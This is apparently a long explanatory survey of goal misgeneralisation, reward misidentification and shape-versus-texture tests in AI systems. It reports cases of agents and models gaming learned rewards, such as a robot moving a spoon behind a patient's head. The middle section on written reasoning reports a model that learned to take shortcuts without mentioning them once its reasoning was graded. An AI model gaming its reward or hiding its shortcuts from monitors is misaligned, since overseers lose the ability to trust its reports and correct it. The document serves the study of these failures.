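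In another of their experiments, the agent learned to pursue a means as a goal. It moved through a maze collecting keys, each of which could open one chest, and earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. At test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

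### How many diagnostic levels are enough?

The 2% figure from CoinRun doesn't hold generally. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a simple argument for why a small share of diagnostic levels may not be enough. Suppose a share α of the training levels are diagnostic and an agent can earn between 0 and 1 on each level. An agent that pursues the rival goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each diagnostic level, so its average loss is at most α. Training seldom finds the best possible agent. If it can end with any agent whose average is within ε of the best, and α is no greater than ε, it can end with one that pursues the rival goal. Their theorem shows only that this can happen. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more broadly that many ways of training on ambiguous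 cases risk producing the wrong goal, but it too shows only that this is possible.

In their experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal in a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, and in a version of keys and chests, until about 10% of the levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In a third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the rival goal was to reach the dish, about 1% was enough.

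Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy resembles the group-robust training that Sagawa and colleagues used on pictures of birds. An adversary chooses training levels where the agent's regret is high, regret being the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. An agent that heads for the corner therefore soon meets many levels with the cheese elsewhere, and nobody has to label these levels in advance. When 1% of the corner maze levels were diagnostic, every version of the method they tried avoided the wrong goal.

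The most advanced version used exact knowledge of the best possible return, and it worked at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Without that knowledge, the same method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, because it estimated regret badly. The method also needs a reward that is correct on the diagnostic levels, and a way to find or make such levels. Researchers now also use CoinRun to test methods that search for the rival goals.

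We can't tell from these experiments how common goal misgeneralisation is. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers designed many of the examples to produce it, though the agent that followed the anti-expert was an exception.

### Predicting an agent's preferences

It would help to know in advance which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes containing objects such as a red cross or a blue ring. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object each, then retrained eight copies of each agent, each on a different kind of object. The main analysis covered the 12 original agents and the 96 retrained copies. To test an agent, they placed it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 24 kinds of object, some in colours or shapes that no agent had trained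 to reach, made 276 possible pairs, and each agent faced each pair 100 times.

Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects. To test whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess player's rating, with a larger difference between two scores meaning a stronger preference. They fitted each agent's scores to its preferences in three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Across a larger set of nearly 300 agents, including some trained with distracting objects, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure measures how consistent the agents' choices were, not whether anyone could have predicted them from the training.

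Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Brown and Young connect this with earlier findings that convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, favour shape. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, and their agent favoured colour. They trained it to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The particular shape and colour evidently matter too. Even in the Brown and Young mazes, "diamond" had a fitted strength of 3.5, compared with 4.8 for "blue" and 8.9 for "cross".

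An agent trained on one object and then on another still valued features of the first, even those the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the new feature less than it otherwise would have. This resembles gradient starvation, in which a strong feature limits the learning of a weak one.

Brown and Young reproduce these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with a list *w* of ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. An object's features form a list φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks, and its value to the agent is *v* = φ · *Sw*. The table *S* records how readily an agent learns to value each feature, and how learning about one feature affects another. Training on an object raises its value until it reaches a ceiling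 of 1/τ, which changes *w* approximately as follows:

$$w_{\rm new}=w+\frac{1/\tau-v}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\;S^{T}\phi.$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that every feature is equally easy to learn, that learning about one doesn't affect another, that all values start at zero, and that an object's total value can't exceed 1. Training on a red cross then gives "red" and "cross" a value of ½ each. If the next training object is a black cross, it already has a value of ½ because it is a cross, so "black" and "cross" split the remaining ½ and each gain ¼.

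| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Black cross only | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Red cross, then black cross | ½ | ¼ | ¾ |
| Black cross, then red cross | ¼ | ½ | ¾ |

The agent in the third row would prefer a red ring to a black one, although its latest training rewarded it for reaching something black.

The method uses the same 57 fitted parameters for every agent. Given only an agent's training history, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. Brown and Young calculated this figure on the same agents they had used to fit the parameters. But the method also beat the alternatives they tried when tested on agents left out of the fitting, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the preferences of those with two. A variant that ignored the order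 of the stages did almost as well, so the order accounts for little of the overall variation. The evidence comes from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with one random seed per agent.

### A key with no door

A language model brings associations from pretraining to a task described in a prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a text maze to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

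In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when the same maze contained no key. With only 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the instruction to reach the goal competed with an association the model had learned in training between keys and progress in games. Any such effect was fairly weak. In the maze without a door, about 97% of the model's moves were optimal and it nearly always reached the goal. So it seems to have pursued the intended goal rather than a rival one, while something else also influenced its moves.

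### One wrong concept or many drives?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023) that people use "goal misgeneralisation" for two different problems. He imagines two AI systems that both tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen to them during training. The first pursues a concept of happiness that differs from ours in extreme cases. When it becomes powerful enough, it locks each person in a separate cell and pumps them full of opiates. The second has a mixture of drives, such as desires for energy and memory, whose balance happens to produce kind behaviour in training, though it never pursues happiness itself. When it becomes more powerful, that balance is upset and it spends most of its resources on things that have little to do with happiness.

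Developers would have to correct the first system's concept of happiness in the extreme cases, whereas they would have to get the second system to pursue one particular concept in the first place. Soares compares the second system to primates that become clever enough to invent condoms. The primates had other desires that used to result in offspring. They weren't pursuing a concept of genetic fitness, so they haven't misapplied one.

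In both stories, the system's growing ability creates the diagnostic cases. Shah and colleagues observed this on a small scale with an agent that earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was still bad at chopping, "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both required getting better at it. Once it was skilled, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably.

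Soares also answers people who expect a more intelligent AI to avoid such mistakes because it will know what we mean by "happy". He agrees that it will probably know, and says GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people shouldn't count. But the concept a system can explain may differ from the one that guides its actions, even if people use the same word for both, and better understanding would not by itself remove that difference.

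Several commenters disputed the distinction. One, who calls the definition by Langosco and colleagues "our definition", replied that the first system's goal hasn't misgeneralised. If the developers reward an agent for making people happy and it does so with heroin, it still does well on the training objective, so the problem is a misspecified reward.

That distinction is clear in CoinRun, where the game's code determines what a coin is worth wherever it lies. It is less clear for happiness. A reward based on counting smiles might score the drugged prisoners highly, but one based on the developers' considered judgement would score them very low. The opiates could be a case of either problem until someone specifies the reward for situations that never arose in training. The same commenter admitted that it is "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution.

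Another commenter saw the first case as a special case of the second, because both systems end up with the wrong goal and the number of drives behind it is a matter of degree. Brown and Young's maze agents offer some support for this. The model that predicts the agents' choices calculates each object's value by adding separate attractions to colours and shapes, yet the choices are consistent enough to look as if the agents follow a single ranking. The difference still matters for predicting a system's behaviour, because a balance between drives can shift when circumstances change.

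One commenter also objected to the word "misgeneralisation", which they thought implies a natural, correct way to generalise, and proposed "malgeneralization" for an outcome that people don't like. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the usual term. For him, "mis" means contrary to the programmer's intention, as when programmers say that their software did the wrong thing. On that reading, the agent that preferred the yellow gem to the red line misgeneralised if its developers wanted lines, but not if they wanted yellow things. The training mazes fit both goals.

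## What happens when the concept is learned from human judgement?

In CoinRun, the game's code settles what earns reward. Nobody can write such code for "a helpful answer", so developers usually have people compare outputs and train a reward model to predict their choices. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the scores of answers *A* and *B* into a probability that the person prefers *B*:

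$$P(B\text{ preferred to }A)=\frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(B)-r(A))}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −ln *P* for the choices people made, the same loss used to train a cow classifier. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train a second model, the one the public will use, to produce answers that score highly.

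The developers want good answers to get high scores, but their data record only which answers the judge preferred. If the judge chose the better answer in every training pair, "good answer" and "answer the judge prefers" fit the data equally well. The reward model may also have learned a cruder rule that matches the judge's choices, such as "the longer answer". It can therefore score a worse answer higher either because it mispredicts the judge's preference or because the judge would mistakenly prefer that answer.

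### Why optimisation makes it worse

Training a model against a learned reward pushes it towards the reward model's mistakes, because training makes any high-scoring output more likely, including outputs that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. By contrast, a classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows fails on cows at the beach, but its failures don't make such images more common.

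Even mild selection makes a reward model's rare errors more common in the answers it selects. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but has a quirk that makes the reward model score it above every normal answer. Only about two in a thousand random pairs contain such an answer, so getting all of those pairs wrong lowers the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by 0.2 percentage points. If a system writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*N*, it returns a quirky answer 0.4% of the time when choosing from four and 63% of the time when choosing from a thousand. Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the model that writes the answers, so the quirk may become common.

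The held-out comparisons measure how accurately the reward model scores the old model's answers, but afterwards the reward model needs to be accurate on the answers that the new model learns to give.

### A spoon behind the head

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much a learned reward harmed performance in three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers used each task's true reward, written in code, to label 52,326 comparisons between recordings of better and worse attempts, then trained a reward model on the comparisons alone. They trained some robots on this learned reward and others on the true one. The table gives averages over three runs.

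| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor optimisation can't explain the failures. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave the robots trained on it an average score of 277 and the far more successful robots 124, so the optimiser had found behaviour that the learned reward scored highly. Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for cases where a learned reward has a low error on test comparisons but leads to bad behaviour when an agent is trained on it. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct throughout training and the agent still learned the wrong goal.

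In most feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let *d* be the spoon's signed distance from the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The patient needs |*d*| to be small, but |*d*| and *d* are equal when the spoon is in front. The reward model learned to favour lower values of *d*, so the robot scored best by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

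In the reaching task, the reward model correctly ranked a recording in which the arm merely folded up below one in which it reached the target. But faster movement coincided with success slightly more often than not in the recordings, and the model scored an arm that folded up and then spun very fast, which never happened in its training data, far above one that reached the target.

Tien and colleagues then varied the number of distractors, features such as the arm's speed that the reward model receives although the true reward doesn't depend on them. Performance on the reaching task fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors, and removing them all improved it drastically. Removing them did not help with feeding, where the problem was the spoon's position, which the task does depend on.

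Real judges are inconsistent, so the researchers also simulated four imperfect ones. One chose with some randomness, one gave more weight to the end of a recording, one skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robots did much worse, yet the reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high. With the partly random judge and the skipping judge, it was at least as high as with a perfect judge. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

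A measure of distance between reward functions helps locate the problem. On the states in the recordings, rewards learned from noisy judges were closer to the true reward than those learned from a perfect judge, but they were further from it on the states the robots reached during reinforcement learning.

Hiding information from the reward model did more harm than hiding it from the robot. Tien and colleagues used a version of the feeding task in which the learned reward led to 97.3% success. When they removed the food from the reward model's observations, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Without observations of the food, the reward model could not determine whether the patient had been fed. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food.

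The scratching task shows that having the right information may not be enough to learn a concept. A scratch requires contact near the itch, movement since the last contact and limited force. The reward model had data on all three but failed to combine them, even with more comparisons or a larger network. It did much better once the researchers gave it a ready-made feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched.

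Tien and colleagues tried to remedy this with one kind of penalty for behaviour unlike the recordings, but the robot performed even worse because it learned to exploit the penalty too.

Another option is to give the judge better comparisons to make. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built a set of small grid tasks to study what they call reward confusion. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If the recorded agents go straight to the goal and stop there, "the water is still" predicts success as well as "the agent is at the goal". Their method selects the recordings predicted to be most informative and shows those to the judge. On a version with lava, it raised the average return over five random seeds from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because fewer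 seeds ended with the wrong goal. The gain was small on other tasks, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Choosing among recordings also can't help unless at least one shows still water away from the goal.

### Length and flattery

A reward model for a language model can learn easier cues than the speed of an arm. Judges may prefer longer answers, or answers that agree with them, and the reward model can then score length or agreement instead of quality. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to keep such cues out of the score without listing them in advance.

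The CausalRM method splits the network's internal summary of an answer into two lists of numbers and computes the score from the first list alone. A small additional network, called an adversary, is trained to predict the judge's choice from the second list, while training also adjusts the split to make the adversary fail. This pushes whatever predicts the choice into the first list. A separate penalty limits how much information the first list can hold, which is meant to push features such as length into the second.

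Yang and colleagues tested how far the scores still depended on length by grouping preferred solutions to mathematics problems by length and comparing the groups' average scores. Under CausalRM, the averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03. They varied much more under the other reward models, which tended to penalise long solutions in this task. The test is weak, though, because long and short solutions may differ in other ways, such as how difficult the problems they solve are. A stronger test would change only the length of a solution.

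Their test for flattery comes closer to that. In the training data, they put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they put it before 30% of both. The standard reward model scored 59.2% on the test pairs, 11.4 percentage points lower than a standard model trained and tested without the phrase. CausalRM scored 70.6%, a drop of 1.7 points.

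A loss of 11.4 points is larger than it may sound. If the researchers added the phrase to each test answer independently, 42% of pairs had it on exactly one side. Always choosing the answer with the phrase would make a model right on half of those pairs and lower its overall accuracy by only about nine points. The standard model therefore seems to have chosen the answer with the phrase in nearly all of those pairs. But the phrase is a stock opening, and a reward model that ignores it might still reward an answer for agreeing with the user's mistaken opinion.

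The more important test is to have another model optimise the reward. The table compares four reward models on five sets of mathematics problems outside the training data. Before reinforcement learning, the language model solved 80.0% of these problems.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Problems the language model solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM (earlier method) | 82.2% | 88.5% |
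| InfoRM (earlier method) | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

CausalRM comes first in both columns, but accuracy on pairs was a poor guide to how well the other three did. GoalRM had the lowest accuracy and the second-best result. InfoRM's accuracy was within half a point of the standard reward model's, but training against InfoRM made the language model far worse than it was before training. The reward InfoRM predicted and the language model's real performance diverged as training went on, as they had for the robots.

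Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, change the training data instead of the network. Their method, Crome, has a language model list the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance, and rewrite existing answers so that one quality improves or deteriorates. These pairs teach the reward model which changes should affect the score. For changes that shouldn't, Crome attaches two answers to an unrelated question, for which neither is any use, and labels the pair a tie. If Δ is the difference between their scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−Δ</sup>), the loss on a tie is

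$$-\tfrac12\left[\ln\sigma(\Delta)+\ln\sigma(-\Delta)\right],$$

which is smallest when Δ is zero. A reward model that gives the longer answer a higher score whatever the question therefore pays for it on every tied pair.

Srivastava and colleagues tested invariance by altering answers in 23 ways that preserve their meaning, including paraphrases, odd punctuation and irrelevant code, and checking whether the reward model still ranked the answers correctly. In its best configuration, Crome beat RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, on 21 of the 23. It also ranked 87.8% of the unaltered pairs correctly, compared with 82.5% for RRM. But the alterations reduced Crome's accuracy by 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of its lead on altered answers came from its higher accuracy on unaltered ones. Crome also did worse than RRM on the hardest chat comparisons in three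 of six configurations.

Crome kept its advantage over an ordinary reward model when both had more answers to choose from. Srivastava and colleagues had each model pick the best of several answers, and GPT-4 compared their picks. With four candidates, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 28% of the time and the ordinary model's 14% of the time. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45% and 22%. Excluding ties, Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons in both cases.

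CausalRM and Crome mainly address reward models that misrepresent the judges' preferences. CausalRM treats a feature as causal if it helps predict the judges' choices. If the judges like flattery, then flattery does cause their choices, so a perfect model of the judges would reward it. Crome avoids some of this problem by asking a language model what makes an answer good, but the language model then acts as a second judge.

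### When the judge is wrong

Suppose developers train an AI system to say whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer who checks each piece. If every label is right, the system may have learned to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Testing it on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice would show which it learned.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses this example to analyse how developers could get a system to report what it believes about things they can't check. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false. The paper proves that honesty and truthfulness are the same for a sufficiently capable system with enough information,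 so rewarding true answers would reward honest ones. But the developers can only reward answers that agree with their own evaluation.

Let *Y* be the truth about the code, *E* the engineer's verdict and *o* what the system observes. The honest system and the one that predicts the engineer, which the paper calls an evaluation simulator, choose their answers as follows:

$$\text{honest: }\arg\max_y P(Y=y\mid o),\qquad \text{simulator: }\arg\max_y P(E=y\mid o).$$

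The paper calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies, or rules for choosing actions, are best for both goals on every training distribution. It defines an agent as misgeneralising its goal if its policies are best for the intended goal on the training distributions but, on some new distribution, are best for a different goal and very bad for the intended one. This definition is stricter than those of Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues because it requires perfect performance on both the training distributions and the new one. Real agents rarely achieve that, but the requirement makes proofs possible.

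Lemma 1 applies to any goal. Suppose that the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a second goal, that pursuing the second goal is disastrous somewhere outside training, and that training may return any agent that performs perfectly on the training distributions. Because of the ambiguity, an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere also performs perfectly in training. Training may therefore return this agent, even though it fails disastrously somewhere outside training.

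Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. If the engineer would err on some distribution outside training, then a training process that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may produce the simulator, even if the engineer labels every training case correctly.

Theorem 5.1 covers engineers who make learnable mistakes during training, and its conclusion is more pessimistic. A mistake is learnable when the system's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the engineer's verdict. Suppose the system is 95% sure that some code is faulty, but it has seen the engineer miss this kind of fault and expects a verdict of "correct" with probability 80%. The honest answer, "faulty", is then rewarded 20% of the time, and "correct" is rewarded 80% of the time. If training includes such mistakes, every agent that performs perfectly in training is a simulator.

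Unpredictable mistakes are less harmful in theory. If the engineer mislabelled one piece of code in ten at random, a system that assigned a 95% probability to a fault would assign an 86% probability to the verdict "faulty", so the honest answer would still receive the most reward. But the robot experiments suggest that noise can still do damage when a reward model learns from limited data.

| The evaluator's mistakes | Result |
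|---|---|
| None anywhere | The honest agent and the simulator give the same answers |
| Only outside training | Training may return either one, if it is indifferent between them |
| In training, but unpredictable | Honest answers can still earn the most |
| In training and learnable | Every agent that performs perfectly in training is a simulator |

More diagnostic cases helped in CoinRun because the game rewarded the agent correctly wherever the designers put the coin. When a person supplies the labels, more cases can make the problem worse. If the developers add code with subtle flaws and the same engineer labels it, the wrong labels reward the simulator. The new cases help only if someone knows the right answer by other means, for instance because they planted the flaw themselves. According to the paper, better tools can let developers check more facts, but will probably never let them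 check every fact of interest.

### Is training indifferent?

Theorem 5.2 relies heavily on the premise of indifference. As defined in the paper's appendix, training is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may return either. The conclusion needs little further argument once we grant that training may return any agent that performs perfectly in training, and that a simulator is such an agent. The theorem doesn't give a probability for the bad outcome.

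Real training favors some rules over others, as the experiments on simplicity and gradient starvation showed, and here it could favor either answering honestly or simulating the engineer. A system that can find subtle flaws already has the information it needs to answer honestly, whereas a simulator must also predict which flaws the engineer would miss. But a pretrained model was trained on a great deal of text by people who were sometimes mistaken, so "what a person would say" may be one of the easiest concepts for it to use. Predicting that an engineer will approve a piece of code may also take less computation than finding its flaw.

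If developers knew that training reliably favoured the honest agent, the premise of Theorem 5.2 would be false and its conclusion would no longer follow. A weaker bias would make the honest agent more likely, but training could still produce a simulator, for example in one run out of twenty.

The developers would also need evidence of the bias, and good performance in training can't provide it. The paper's example of training that isn't indifferent continues until the agent passes a capability threshold. An incompetent agent would fail, but an honest agent and a simulator could both pass. The developers could distinguish the two using flaws that the engineer misses but someone else knows about. Evidence from inside the model might also distinguish them. The impossibility result doesn't rule this out, because it concerns training that depends only on behaviour.

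A bias towards honesty can have less effect under Theorem 5.1, which doesn't assume indifference. Where the engineer makes learnable mistakes, the honest agent earns less reward than the simulator, so training can return the honest agent only by stopping short of the best possible reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' argument about rare diagnostic levels suggests that training may still do so if the engineer's mistakes affect few enough training cases, because the honest agent then loses very little reward. This becomes less likely as optimisation becomes more exact.

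Both theorems also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The theory doesn't cover a system whose concept of correct code differs slightly from its developers' concept, and the paper lists this among its limitations.

### Training on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to check whether a model is taking shortcuts, meaning ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended. Developers can also train on this judgement, with the same danger. As long as a model mentions every shortcut it takes, "takes no shortcuts" and "mentions no shortcuts" agree. If training penalises the mentions, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

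The two diverged in a small training run that Google analysed to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. The share of these shortcuts that the model took silently rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

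The passage also says that features of the model's solutions that Google associates with such shortcuts became 26% more common, while words related to the shortcuts became 61% less common. Both figures are relative changes, and neither is a direct count of shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts did rise by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, of which the model mentioned about 89, there would be 126 at the end, of which it mentioned about 80. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only about 10%, and unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled. In that case, someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

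In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them.

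## Which test cases separate a shared concept from a match?

A model's answer to a case is evidence of whether it has the intended concept or a rival only if the two concepts disagree about that case. An ordinary test may contain hardly any of these diagnostic cases. If the concepts differ on 0.1% of cases, a model with the rival concept will get about one extra item wrong on an ordinary 1,000-item test. Nobody will notice that mistake if the model makes 50 others for other reasons. There is also a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) that the test contains no diagnostic cases at all.

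A single diagnostic item can be worth a great deal. Models slip, so suppose that a model departs from its own concept 5% of the time, whichever concept that is, and that each item has two possible answers. On a diagnostic item, a model with the intended concept gives the intended answer 95% of the time. A model with the rival concept gives it only by slipping, 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an intended answer changes the odds as follows:

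$$\frac{P(\text{intended}\mid\text{answer})}{P(\text{rival}\mid\text{answer})}=\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{rival})}.$$

Each diagnostic item answered the intended way raises the odds for the intended concept by a factor of 19. On an ordinary item, both models give the right answer 95% of the time, so the factor is 1 and no number of such items changes the odds. If someone starts out thinking the rival is 100 times as likely, two diagnostic items answered the intended way multiply the odds by 361 and make the intended concept more likely by about 3.6 to 1.

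Multiplying the factors is legitimate only if the model's slips are independent. If a tester writes 100 items from one template and a quirk of its wording makes the model slip on all of them, the 100 items provide no more evidence than one. Even if the results on any two items have a correlation of only 0.5, the average over 100 items is about as precise as an average over two independent ones. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026), which tests a model that reads a written policy and picks an action, accounts for dependence between its 300 items by grouping them into 150 pairs and resampling whole pairs to calculate margins of error. Even with this correction, another rival concept may agree with the intended one on every item a template can produce, and more items from that template will never distinguish the two.

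The factor of 19 also assumes that the model has one concept or the other, but it may respond to both cues. If ten diagnostic items split five and five, that result is about 4,000 times as likely from a model that gives each answer half the time as from a model with either pure concept. But a model could score near 50% by blending the cues, by guessing, or by following the intended concept on some kinds of case and the rival on others.

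One way to detect a blend is to make the cues disagree slightly about a quantity. If a picture indicates 10 and a caption indicates 12, an answer of 11.5 gives the picture a weight of a quarter. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports such an experiment on six models that accept images and text. All six gave the image more weight when an ideal observer would have relied on it more. In two models, the weight rose almost exactly as steeply as the ideal, and in the weakest it rose about a quarter as steeply. A test that made the models choose between two labels would not have revealed these weights.

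### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In photographs, an object's shape and texture usually go together, so a network could recognise elephants by either. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They began with 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, such as fur or rows of bottles, from 16 categories. They used only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so later errors could not come from failing to recognise the original object or texture. A program then repainted the objects with these textures, producing 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin.

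People and networks assigned each image to one of the 16 categories. If *n*<sub>*s*</sub> answers match the shape and *n*<sub>*t*</sub> match the texture, the shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture don't count toward the shape bias. The shape bias was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50, the network from the experiment with fifty seeds. The other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues also tested silhouettes and outlines. The networks did badly on these, but they may have failed only because the images were unfamiliar, since silhouettes and outlines look so unlike photographs. The conflict images look more like photographs and contain evidence for both answers.

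The same network design can learn to prefer shape. When the researchers trained a new ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, texture no longer predicted the label, and the shape bias rose to 81%.

Later models mostly fall between these extremes. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% when they chose from a list of categories. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved one model's score as low as 49% and as high as 72% without much effect on its accuracy. That model evidently had access to both shape and texture, so a score of 60% would poorly describe the concept it had learned. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard image networks still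 favour texture on conflict images and that training them with language moves them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that the balance between shape and texture differs greatly between object categories, which an average score can hide.

The experiment's design gives good reason to distrust the exact percentages. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainting carries over colours and bits of outline as well as texture. The texture also covers the background, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. The human volunteers answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

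Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the ratio does not reflect how often a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising texture. The ratio also depends on which answers are permitted. When networks could choose from all the labels they had learned, they identified the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21% on average. When they could choose only from the test's own categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the ratio is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same networks and images.

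Burgert and colleagues removed cues instead of setting them against each other. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut the image into squares and shuffled them to destroy the shape. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy without texture. It kept 83% when they shuffled nine squares, which breaks up the overall outline, but only 28% when they shuffled 36, which also breaks up the parts. People kept 76% with 36 squares. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and that newer training methods greatly reduce this dependence.

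These results contradict the conflict experiment less directly than the two titles suggest. Removing a cue tests whether a network can do without it, not which cue prevails when the two disagree. A network that can use either cue will lose little when one is removed, but it may still favour texture in a conflict. The shuffled squares also raise the earlier problem of unfamiliar images, because their edges create lines that no photograph contains.

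Rearranging the parts of an image avoids some of these difficulties. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores only if it classifies both pictures correctly. A rule that considers which patches are present but ignores their positions gives both pictures the same answer, so it never scores. Guessing among the nine categories succeeds about 1% of the time.

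Two of the 86 models that Doshi and colleagues tested have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.4% and 75.0%. On the anagrams, the first scored 23.6% and the second, which had learned from images paired with text, scored 77.8%. Training on repainted photographs greatly raises shape bias but had little or no effect on anagram scores, so it seems to teach a network to ignore texture more than to use the arrangement of parts.

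### Changing one detail

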